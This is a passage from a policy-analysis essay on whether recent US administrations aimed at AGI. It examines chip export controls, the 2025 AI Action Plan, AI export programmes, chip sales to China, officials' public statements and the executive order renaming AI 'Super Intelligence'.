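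Sullivan gave powerful AI a larger role in his account. He said chips were needed both for particular weapons and for "super powerful AI" that could bring a massive military and intelligence advantage. Large language models, he said, had changed his team's view of what to restrict. He also said he wanted the United States to win the race to AGI, or whatever people preferred to call it, and that denying China the best chips would help.

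These accounts are compatible, since a policy can have several good reasons. The controls are good evidence that the administration wanted to stay ahead of China in AI. They are rather poor evidence that it expected AGI, because officials who expected only better code-breaking and weapons design would also have had grounds to impose them.

The two measures of January 2025 were about where companies would build. The Diffusion Rule effectively gave Washington control over where in the world AI data centres could go, according to *AI Decrypted 2025* (2025), the annual report of the consultancy DGA Group. Sullivan had previewed the policy in his October speech as a way to protect the most advanced technology while promoting AI's spread abroad. He has since said that he wants the world to run on American chips but the leading training runs to stay in the United States. The data-centre order served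 the aim of keeping training at home. Companies would lease the land, pay for construction and supply clean power, so the order at most enabled AGI.

### Did the government know that AGI was coming?

On 4 March 2025 the New York Times published Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Klein had also come to believe that AGI was coming. Lee (2025) reported in *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* that Buchanan believed transformative AI would probably arrive before the end of the decade and had been urging journalists and policymakers to take this more seriously. Buchanan told Klein that the Biden team had been laying a foundation for something that would not arrive during its term, which the next administration would have to deal with.

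He had been more guarded while he worked at the White House. At the CSIS event in December 2024, he described the memorandum as a response to general-purpose systems "without getting into the AGI discussion", and said such systems had tremendous value for national security "even if they're not general intelligence". This is probably the best short description of the document, which directs agencies to prepare for models that can do many things. Its instructions make sense whether or not those models ever amount to AGI.

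By late 2025 Buchanan saw no sign of progress slowing. He said the best evidence so far that AI could speed up its own development was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a better way to multiply matrices, one of the basic operations in training AI. But he said he would never advise a nation to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", although he would not advise it to give up preeminence in AI either. His great fear was that America would repeat the mistake of Britain and France, which invented the tank only for Germany to work out how to use it. Buchanan now does some advising for Anthropic, which benefits when people believe forecasts like his, but he was already arguing in 2020, before Anthropic existed, that computing power was central to AI.

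Sullivan was less sure. In his October 2024 speech, he said some experts thought AI would keep improving exponentially and might transform the world well within the decade. Others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would, so applying existing AI would matter most. He said the government had to be ready for either outcome and anything in between. Asked in 2025 how "AGI pilled" he was, he called powerful AI within a couple of years a "distinct possibility" but said it was not certain even by 2030. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research within a few years, and sent it to many people to ask how plausible it was.

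Sullivan has kept to this approach. In January 2026 he and Feldman published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a Foreign Affairs article that sets out eight possible futures for AI competition instead of assuming one. He may have used the approach earlier too. An excerpt in Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?* describes a planning exercise he convened in 2022 on a possible AI arms race with China, perhaps including the arrival of AGI. If the report is right, some officials were considering AGI before ChatGPT came out, as one contingency among several.

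The headline therefore claimed too much. Buchanan thought transformative AI was likely, Sullivan thought it was possible, and the memorandum they both worked on uses the word "may". In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI forecasts, objected that Klein was too certain that AGI was imminent. Buchanan's forecast has held up reasonably well. Eighteen months after the interview, Huang and Brockman were announcing that AGI had arrived, though not by any agreed definition.

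Klein himself raised a harder objection, asking why officials had done so little if they really believed that perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away. Testing was voluntary, and the main obligation on companies was to share safety data. He wondered whether the policy debate was about anything at all. On this view, the officials did not fully believe what they were saying or had not thought through what it implied.

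Buchanan replied that someone can see a transformative technology coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027. He argued that a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He said chip controls were worth imposing early because they made sense in almost any future and gained time, and that the AI Safety Institute would give the next administration somewhere to start. The controls were also a substantial response, since they cut China off from the best products of one of America's most valuable companies.

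Officials could take AGI seriously and still produce modest policies, because Sullivan's uncertainty was real, Congress had provided no new money, and private companies controlled the technology. That is a decent answer to the charge of insincerity. The modest policies are better evidence of what officials wanted. A government that wanted to build AGI would not have lacked ideas, since the U.S.-China Commission and the Special Competitive Studies Project were both about to propose crash programmes. The Biden administration proposed nothing similar. Buchanan recalled that for practically his whole time in the White House he could not even use current AI models on his government computer.

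The AI Now Institute, a left-leaning research group critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the Biden and Trump administrations both acted as "chief enabler" of American firms racing to AGI, through investment, executive power and the same reluctance to regulate. The charge of enabling is largely fair in Biden's case. His administration helped the frontier laboratories with visas, permits and counterintelligence, and it kept safety testing voluntary. It is less clear that AGI was the reason, given how much of the memorandum is about procurement rules and staff training.

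Klein's objection is strongest against the administration's preparations. If AGI was a distinct possibility within a few years, someone needed to decide in advance what would happen when a test found something alarming. Under section 3.3(e)(iv), if an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the AI Safety Institute would pass the finding to the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. Unless the classified annex goes further, the memorandum had no plan for what to do if the developer ignored the recommendations.

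## What does the 2025 AI Action Plan try to achieve?

President Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which makes it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order says this is meant to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. It doesn't define "dominance", and it uses the U.S. Code's broad definition of AI, so a country could dominate AI by selling most of the world's AI software, owning most of its chips or building AGI first.

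The order's immediate instructions mostly concerned Biden's rules. Officials had to find and undo any measures that hindered US dominance in AI, and the White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The order left the rest to an action plan, which the president's advisers on science, AI and national security had to deliver within 180 days.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, with an introduction signed by presidential advisers Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio. The plan does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence. By itself, this is weak evidence that the plan does not aim at AGI, especially because the plan has a short horizon and describes its goals as ones "for near-term execution".

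But Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI was also near-term, and the AI Action Plan adopted neither that forecast nor the Foundation for American Innovation's proposal for a centre to monitor frontier development.

### Thirty headings

The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The government's web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists 30 headings under these pillars. The headings fall into roughly five groups, based on what most of their recommendations would have agencies do.

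| Group | Headings | What they cover | Doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 9 | AI in industry, science, government and the armed forces; help for workers; deregulation; free speech and political bias in models; open models; robots and drones | Deregulation, political bias, open models, robots and drones |
| Infrastructure | 5 | Permits, the power grid, chip factories, high-security data centres, skilled trades | High-security data centres |
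| Exports and export controls | 5 | Selling American AI abroad; countering China in international bodies; tighter controls (three headings) | Countering China in international bodies |
| Frontier research | 3 | New approaches to AI; interpretability and control; scientific datasets | Interpretability and control, datasets |
| Testing and preparation | 8 | Evaluation methods; tests of frontier models; cybersecurity; secure design; incident response; biosecurity; protecting AI developers from theft; deepfakes in court | Protecting developers, deepfakes |

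Adoption is the largest group, with nine headings, but four of them may not belong there. Without those four, it would have five, fewer than testing and preparation. Deregulation, for example, helps a company training AGI as much as it helps a hospital installing a chatbot. The heading on open models, which anyone can download and modify, recommends more computing power for academics as well as wider use by small businesses.

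The number of headings on frontier research depends less on such choices, since adding open models and AI for science would bring it to only five of the 30.

The recommendations under each heading are more informative than a count of headings, which gives the power grid and courtroom deepfakes the same weight. "Advance the Science of AI" is the section that comes closest to an AGI programme. It describes language models as a paradigm shift and says future breakthroughs may change what AI can do just as much. It calls for the United States to lead in discovering "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI", according to AGORA's copy of the plan. A government might write a very similar section if it wanted AGI but doubted that current methods would achieve it.

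A plan aimed at AGI would probably also make more than one recommendation under this heading. The only one is to prioritise investment in this research and to reflect that priority in a later research strategy. There is no budget or target for AI capability, and the only task is writing that strategy, which OSTP was to lead. The heading on AI adoption in government has six recommendations, including a purchasing system under a named agency and access to frontier language models for every employee whose work could benefit.

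### What would count as winning?

The 2025 AI Action Plan's introduction says that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. An ecosystem in this sense runs from chips to applications and the companies that build on them, so its size is closer to market share than to an invention. The next sentence compares AI with the space race. If meant seriously, this comparison would suggest a different goal, which is to build a particular machine first, as the United States won the space race by landing people on the Moon. Later in the introduction, the plan aims to make American AI "the gold standard for AI worldwide", with allies building on it.

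Market share and standards tend to go together, because developers prefer to build on what everyone else uses. The United States could have both with today's models. Building AGI might not secure either if most other countries were already running their hospitals and ministries on cheaper Chinese models.

Most of the other evidence also favours this commercial reading. The web summary includes a line that is not in the plan itself: "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth". According to the chapter on diplomacy, the "distribution and diffusion" of American technology will stop rivals from making America's allies dependent on their technology. "Diffusion" is Ding's term, though Ding is mainly concerned with diffusion at home.

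Kratsios has explained the plan in similar terms. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he summarized it to the House Science Committee as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. At an Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting in 2025, he had argued that the real AI revolution would come from what people do with frontier systems.

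The plan's demand for "the most powerful AI systems in the world" is the phrase that best fits a race to AGI. But the standard is relative, and the United States already met it when the plan came out.

### Exporting the full stack

On the day the plan came out, Trump signed *Executive Order 14320* (2025) to carry out the plan's main export proposal. The order set up a programme to sell allies American chips, cloud services, models and applications as one package.

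1. The Commerce Department had 90 days to create the programme, and then had to invite proposals from groups of companies.
2. Each group must offer a whole package: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, security measures, and applications for uses such as health care or farming. It must also name its target countries, explain who will build, own and run the data centres, and list the federal help it wants.
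3. Commerce chooses the priority packages, in consultation with OSTP and the State, Defense and Energy departments.
4. A group of agencies chaired by the secretary of state lines up federal support. This can include loans and guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

The order's opening section calls for the United States to lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities" and for worldwide adoption of its technology, but the order's mechanisms support only adoption. The conditions for federal help cover the range of products in a package, its destination countries and compliance with export controls. They set no minimum level of capability, so a package built around a modest model could qualify.

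By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications, three times its internal estimate. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) quotes the Commerce official David Fogel calling this "a race America has to win", using "race" to refer to sales. Officials warned that they had too few staff for the work. At the end of August, according to the Wilson Center, Commerce had not publicly named any priority packages, and there was no public sign of federal financing for one.

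On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 groups. Stan (2026) explains in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that American commercial diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu". ("SI" is the administration's new abbreviation for AI.) The groups get priority in talks between governments, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, although a referral does not guarantee a loan. The package from Salesforce, a business software company, combines cloud hosting and data management with AI agents that run on Salesforce's own models and on other companies'. Since 30 November, a second phase has let companies apply for single deals without offering the full stack.

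Commerce is also setting up a National SI Center. The International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes it as the main national gateway for exports, though the name might suggest a laboratory for superintelligence.

The largest recent deal came a week after the 33 designations. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate there. The deal's security conditions include checks on customers and remote access.

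A government gathering compute for a national AGI effort would have little reason to send so much of it to the Gulf. It might still accept the deal if it thought that American companies could use most of the chips or that Qatar would otherwise buy from China.

Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil doubt that the export programme is much of a strategy. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), they argue that the administration needs to treat it as economic statecraft instead of a way to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The test of their criticism will be whether the packages reach countries that would otherwise have bought Chinese technology, which a list of 33 sellers can't show.

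### Selling chips to China

The AI Action Plan calls keeping advanced compute from US adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security". It recommends using location features on chips to check that none end up in countries of concern. Nine days before the plan came out, however, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume selling its H20 chip to China.

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier export limits. In April 2025 the administration began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. After the administration reversed that decision in July, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 as well, with the government taking 25%. By the measure Commerce uses in its export rules, the H200 has more than six times the processing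 performance of the H20.

A Commerce rule put this into effect in January 2026. Officials had previously refused licences for chips as powerful as the H200 by default, but under the rule they would judge each application case by case. The exporter must show that the sale will not leave American customers short, and shipments of a chip to China cannot exceed half the volume sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must have procedures to prevent military use.

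The administration argues that selling chips to China keeps the country dependent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Sacks argued that a ban would hand the whole Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, which could use the revenue to improve and compete abroad. The government has also held back Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, so that China would always be buying an older generation.

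Critics reply that a shortage of compute is the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. Dario Amodei, whose company competes with those laboratories, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, it would make no sense to shorten that lead for a share of Nvidia's revenue. Sullivan had defended Biden's chip controls on similar grounds.

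So far, few chips have actually gone to China.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of Nvidia's H200 chips (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The following month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) carried a Reuters report that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. American licences are understood to allow each company up to 100,000, most of which must stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia still forecast no data-centre revenue from China (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026).

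These figures weaken both arguments. Shipments this small are unlikely to have reduced the US lead by much. They have not made China dependent either, and James judged that it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips dominated the market.

But the permission is better evidence of what the government wants than the number of chips is. The dependence argument relies on AI being a market in which customers get used to a supplier, as they do with operating systems. That argument makes much more sense for a government that wants the world to run on American technology for decades than for one that expects the race to AGI to be decided within a few years. Other motives may have mattered, including the revenue and a trade truce with Beijing, but they also support the conclusion that winning that race was not the administration's overriding concern in late 2025.

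Policy has since become somewhat stricter. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent time on American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre they know will supply a significant volume of compute to companies based in China or other countries of concern. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need one too, because of the risk that chips will be passed on. The rule also formally rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

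The bureau wants to hinder these companies from using American chips to train advanced models, which is close to the reasoning of an AGI race. It exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run, so its target is advanced AI. But the dangers it lists are better weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation, and do not include AGI. The timing may also have had little to do with strategy, since Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, now Nvidia's former chief executive.

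### The passages that best fit AGI

A few of the plan's recommendations look more like those of a government that takes AGI seriously. The plan acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), AI control (methods for keeping a model within limits) and resistance to attack. The programme would be led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative military research. People worried about losing control of AGI have asked for this kind of research for years.

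The AI Action Plan gives a more ordinary reason for research into how AI models work. Unpredictable models are hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake, so understanding them would let the armed forces use more AI. An officer responsible for targeting software would want this research even if nobody ever built AGI.

The plan also directs CAISI to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Because American models are ahead, their dangers show what adversaries will have later. The plan also asks intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, though it oddly puts this under the heading on adoption. Both recommendations count as preparation, at least for AI much more capable than today's.

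The plan's proposal for high-security data centres is the closest match to what Aschenbrenner and others wanted. The plan calls for facilities able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" and refers to the "vastly expanded capabilities" that AI could have in future. A state AGI project would need such facilities, but these are for running models on secret military and intelligence data, and the plan does not propose training a frontier model in them. Its only recommendation for protecting private laboratories from spies and insiders is that agencies collaborate with the laboratories.

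The plan can be criticized for avoiding the hardest problem, an AI system that escapes its operators' control. Its introduction promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks", but the plan never discusses this one. Biden's memorandum at least asked for tests of whether a model could automate the development of other models. The plan's list of dangers omits that capability and concentrates on what people might do with AI.

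The plan's measures arguably don't depend on whether it uses the word "AGI." Tests for dangerous abilities can catch a dangerous model whatever it is called. Interpretability research is as useful to someone who fears AGI as to someone who wants reliable drones, and it may get more support in Washington if it is presented as a way to make drones reliable.

This approach works well for research but less well for planning, because officials who never mention loss of control have no reason to decide what would count as evidence of it or who would have the power to stop a company. The plan handles these questions no better than the memorandum that preceded it.

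### What agencies carried out

The fullest audit so far is the Wilson Center's, which covers the period to 27 August 2026 and counts 103 recommendations. (GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* puts the number at more than 90.)

| Status in August 2026 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Public output completed | 7 |
| Partly carried out | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" is a generous term here, because it means an agency has produced the public document, programme or other administrative output the plan asked for. Most of the evidence is guidance, calls for proposals, task forces and purchasing arrangements. The audit found much less evidence of money spent, workers trained or infrastructure in operation. It reports the most progress where a department could satisfy a recommendation by issuing something itself, and less where the department needed appropriations,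 construction or a foreign government's agreement. Some of the work on the 33 unverifiable items may be secret, so they are not necessarily failures.

Several programmes to spread AI have substantial funding. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories that scientists can use remotely, with $380 million of that coming from its own funds. Its scheme for sharing computing resources has supported more than 600 research teams. The Labor Department announced about $50 million in retraining grants. Agencies also gained new ways to buy commercial AI. They selected federal sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed data centre or new power supply that it could attribute to the plan.

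The record on testing and security is more mixed. CAISI has published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with its British counterpart, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. All three models are Chinese, so the reports are more informative about the competition than about the dangers of the most capable American systems. The standards institute has drafted an analysis of security gaps in AI data centres, and a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a roadmap for high-security computing. The plan also called for stricter enforcement for DNA synthesis companies, which could unknowingly supply someone building a pathogen, but the audit found no sign of it.

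Whitford and Dress (2026) write in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the plan's emphasis on national security looked prescient after large advances in AI's cyber and autonomous abilities, but that the White House's response had "veered" from the document. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to temporarily restrict foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, after some of the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. The plan's recommendations on export controls, however, were mainly about chips and the machines that make them.

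## Do the officials who set policy expect AGI, and what do they mean by "Super Intelligence"?

David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", argued in a post on X on 9 August 2025 that predictions of a sudden leap to AGI had been wrong. The AI Action Plan had come out seventeen days earlier. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main message was that one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. Someone could doubt that one model will dominate and still expect AGI within a few years.

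### Sacks's case against a rapid take-off

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full. Sacks was arguing against the prediction that the leading model would improve itself, outpace its rivals and soon become a "godlike superintelligence". That prediction is close to the first stage of the argument for a decisive lead.

Sacks made three observations against the rapid take-off theory. The leading models were getting similar benchmark scores. Companies kept overtaking each other with new releases, which he thought should be impossible once one of them had taken off. And models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, while the theory predicted a single model best at everything.

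These are good reasons to think no take-off had started by August 2025, but much weaker reasons to think none would start later. Companies would look about as evenly matched one year away from a model that could improve itself as they would fifty years away. Sacks partly accepted this, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might still end up with a few dominant companies once the investment boom was over.

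He thought conditions were about right for the time being. Five big American companies were competing at the frontier. Open models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost, which would appeal to customers who cared more about price and control. Start-ups would build specialised products on general models. People would still have to choose the goals, supply the context and check the results.

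Sacks most feared an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. He thought this was the most likely dystopia, and that competition between several strong companies made such an alliance harder to form. A government-run AGI cluster, like the one the Special Competitive Studies Project had proposed that January, would bring the state and the most powerful systems together, so Sacks had a reason to oppose such a project even if he had expected it to succeed.

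### Three claims that sound alike

An official who sounds sceptical about AGI could be making any of three claims, which have different consequences for policy. Sacks sounds sceptical, but he isn't necessarily saying that AGI isn't coming.

| Claim | A reason to believe it | What it implies for a government |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is not near | Models still need people to set their goals and check their work | There is no hurry to build AGI or plan for it |
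| "AGI" is an unhelpful term | Published definitions measure different things | Very little, since a government could want the same systems under another name |
| No company or country will pull far ahead | Rivals keep catching up | Being first matters less than having the most customers |

Sacks argued mainly that nobody would pull far ahead. He called AGI "overhyped" only in passing, while dismissing predictions of mass unemployment. His point that models could not set their own objectives also suggests he thought AGI was some way off, but he didn't give a date. If the five American companies he mentioned all built AGI within a few months of each other, he would still be right that nobody pulled far ahead, even though he was wrong to call AGI overhyped.

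Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, was more direct about timing. He wrote on X in the same month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively disproved it. OpenAI had released GPT-5 only days before, and many users had expected more from it. But a single release is weak evidence about a trend, and about a year later OpenAI's president announced the "AGI era".

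Michael Kratsios, who directs OSTP and is the president's science adviser, has mostly talked about other things. At the Asia-Pacific ministerial meeting in 2025, he said he had come to discuss technologies that were ready to apply and not merely their future potential, according to the Wilson Center. In a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, he presented advances in AI as opportunities for growth, science and national competitiveness, and argued against new international bodies that might constrain them, according to the law firm Wiley's summary in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Both speeches are consistent with any of the three views, or with none of them.

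Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. But in a New York Times interview that May, he said he had read *AI 2027*, the scenario Sullivan was passing around. He doubted that the United States could safely pause if China might not. This suggests he took the possibility of fast progress seriously, though he did not predict it.

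### Who is still in government

Sacks was AI czar when he made his argument, but he no longer holds that post. Reuters reported on 26 March 2026 that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had run out. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that this status limited him to 130 days of service, which he had spread out. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Kratsios.

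The council, which Sacks co-chairs, can make recommendations but does not run a department. Its members are volunteers from outside the federal government, and Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, notes that almost all of the first 13 were current or former chief executives of big technology companies. At least one of them, Mark Zuckerberg, is trying to go beyond AGI, and his company has a laboratory for building superintelligence.

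Kratsios remains the president's science adviser, and Vance is still vice president. In October 2026, Vance joined the new Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

### Did better models change anyone's mind?

In January 2026, two months before he left, Sacks said that Americans could lose the AI race through pessimism, Fortune (2026) reported. His argument was about public attitudes and regulation, and it could apply as easily to a race for customers as to a race for AGI.

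By June he sounded more urgent. He told a television interviewer that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He was arguing against an agency that would approve AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He also conceded that Mythos, an Anthropic model, was "at the level of a cyber weapon", a milder version of the warning that Anthropic's leaders had reportedly given the White House in March, when they called it an "unstoppable weapon".

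Sacks's remark about months doesn't fit easily with his post of the previous August. If rivals keep overtaking each other and customers matter most, a regulatory delay of two or three months should be a nuisance but hardly a threat to the whole contest. The remark is just as hard to square with the chip sales to China that he had defended while in office, unless he thought making China dependent on those chips was worth a shorter lead. The simplest explanation is that he uses the urgency of a race mainly to argue against rules.

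In September Sacks still thought fears about AI were "becoming a panic", and held that developers were responsible for making their technology safe (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). But he had grown more worried about concentrated power since the previous year, when he was celebrating five strong competitors. Shortform's *GPT-6 Hits AGI?* (2026), a summary of an episode of the podcast he co-hosts, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly at the frontier, with open models competing mainly on price. According to the summary, Sacks thought the choice between an open ecosystem and a centralised duopoly would be a defining one for AI.

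The clearest sign of a change came at the end of October, when Sacks accused Anthropic of pushing ahead very fast with recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. He described Dario Amodei's call to control the pace of development as a kind of alibi. If self-improvement later went badly wrong, the company could say that it had wanted to slow down and everyone else had refused. Sacks thought Amodei must have known that the world would never agree to slow down. A Chinese version of Sacks's remarks appears in a post by 历史的进城 (2026), *萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明*.

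The accusation makes little sense unless Sacks believed that companies were seriously attempting self-improvement. In 2025 he had dismissed the prediction that a model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. He hasn't necessarily contradicted himself, because he could still argue that a company can try to automate research without gaining an unbeatable lead. He seems to have changed his mind about what the companies are doing, but hardly at all about government policy.

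Sacks is an investor and political advocate as well as an adviser, so his public statements are an imperfect guide to what he believes. Still, his estimate of AI's power rose during 2026 while his opposition to heavy regulation did not change. This suggests that a sceptical official will not necessarily start to want a state AGI programme as models improve.

### Trump on danger and the race

In September 2026, Amodei again urged the leading AI companies to coordinate a slower pace of development, adopt safety standards and let independent experts audit their models. President Trump responded in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network.

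The president called fears of an existential crisis a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart, (High IQ) President". He argued that the United States was ahead of "China and all others" and that restrictions on American companies would only benefit Chinese ones. He also claimed that his administration had stopped "AI people" from "doing bad things", without saying what they were.

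Trump wrote about danger and competition but did not say whether he expected AGI. A president could call extinction a hoax because he thought AGI was years away, or because he expected it next year and assumed people would control it easily. China's foreign ministry dismissed existential fears in the same week, even though China's main AI strategy focuses on applications. So rejecting the warnings is a poor indicator of whether a government wants to build AGI.

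The posts are better evidence that Trump wanted private development to continue at full speed. Several of the companies involved are trying to build AGI, so this amounts to support for enabling it. He was also responding to a political threat, as protests against data centres were spreading and some of his allies had broken with him before the midterm elections. Vivek Ramaswamy, running for governor of Ohio, and Mike Rogers, running for the Senate in Michigan, both backed efforts to halt data-centre construction in their states.

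### The order that renamed AI

Two weeks after those posts, Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a name for AI, a term that many of the people issuing the warnings use for what they fear most. He had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order that followed cites no other consultation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

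Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on 29 September 2026. The White House fact sheet released that day, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), presents "Super Intelligence" as a replacement for the term "Artificial Intelligence", which it says implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the older term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.

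The order has three main parts, which Wiley's analysis sets out:

1. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.
2. For the purposes of the order, the new term covers whatever already counts as AI under section 9401(3) of title 15.
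3. Kratsios must propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", including any changes to the existing definition of AI, and recommend how the executive branch should put it into effect.

The order changed the name but not its legal scope, so in official language a spam filter now counts as "Super Intelligence". Within days, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary technical standards, announced that it was updating its communications.

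Kratsios had 60 days, which ran out on 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by 5 December, but he could have met the deadline by giving the White House a draft that it has not released.

The content of that draft matters more than the renaming did. If Kratsios just relabels the existing definition, Congress would have only minor wording changes to make. If he limits "Super Intelligence" to systems above some level of ability, he would be proposing a legal standard for very advanced general AI, which federal strategy has lacked. But the current definition supports research and standards programmes at several agencies, and a narrower one might leave ordinary AI outside laws that Congress wrote to cover it. Wiley expects the proposal to build on the points in Kratsios's UN speech, which were about growth, testing, cybersecurity and exports, so a simple relabelling looks more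 likely.

### Does the new name reveal an aim?

The order can be read as simply renaming all AI, which reveals nothing about what the government wants to build. The way Trump chose the name supports this reading. He took it from a speech to an executive order in about a week, based on an online poll, and he had already renamed a gulf and a lake. The reason given in the fact sheet concerns the technology's image. The order sets no level of ability for the government to reach and leaves the legal scope of AI unchanged, so it fails the test of stated aim despite its title.

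The other reading is that Trump has publicly committed the government to ever more powerful AI. He chose "superintelligence", which already had a meaning, when he could have picked a word with no history. Journalists pointed this out before he signed, including in *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) and *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (Tech Times UK, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the heads of several frontier laboratories were at the White House on the day of the signing to agree a separate accord.

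Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that Trump has entered a dispute about where AI is heading. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen hope that increasingly powerful AI will bring extraordinary scientific progress and prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it could cause human extinction. To people who share their fear, a president who celebrates the term has sided with the optimists.

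Blazakis is probably right about the politics. In October Trump called "Super Intelligence" the "more accurate term" and wrote that people who refused to use it were "THE ENEMY!" He is unlikely to treat superintelligence, in the usual sense, as something to avoid. But he can approve of powerful AI without committing the government to build it. Calling the term accurate is even evidence against such a commitment, because if the systems already on sale deserve the name, the United States has already reached superintelligence and only has to use and sell it.

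The renaming makes it harder for officials to discuss AI that would be far better than people at nearly everything. Read literally, an agency's contingency plan for "Super Intelligence" would cover chatbots and recommendation software. Officials can still describe more advanced systems in other words, as Biden's 2023 order did for models with dangerous abilities, but they will have to do so deliberately. Anyone searching federal documents for evidence of interest in superintelligence will now find the phrase in documents about all kinds of AI.

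So the view that the order reveals nothing is closer to the truth, at least until Kratsios's definition appears. If it sets a threshold based on ability, that view should be reconsidered, especially if a later order or budget request required an agency to reach that threshold.

### How much officials' beliefs can prove

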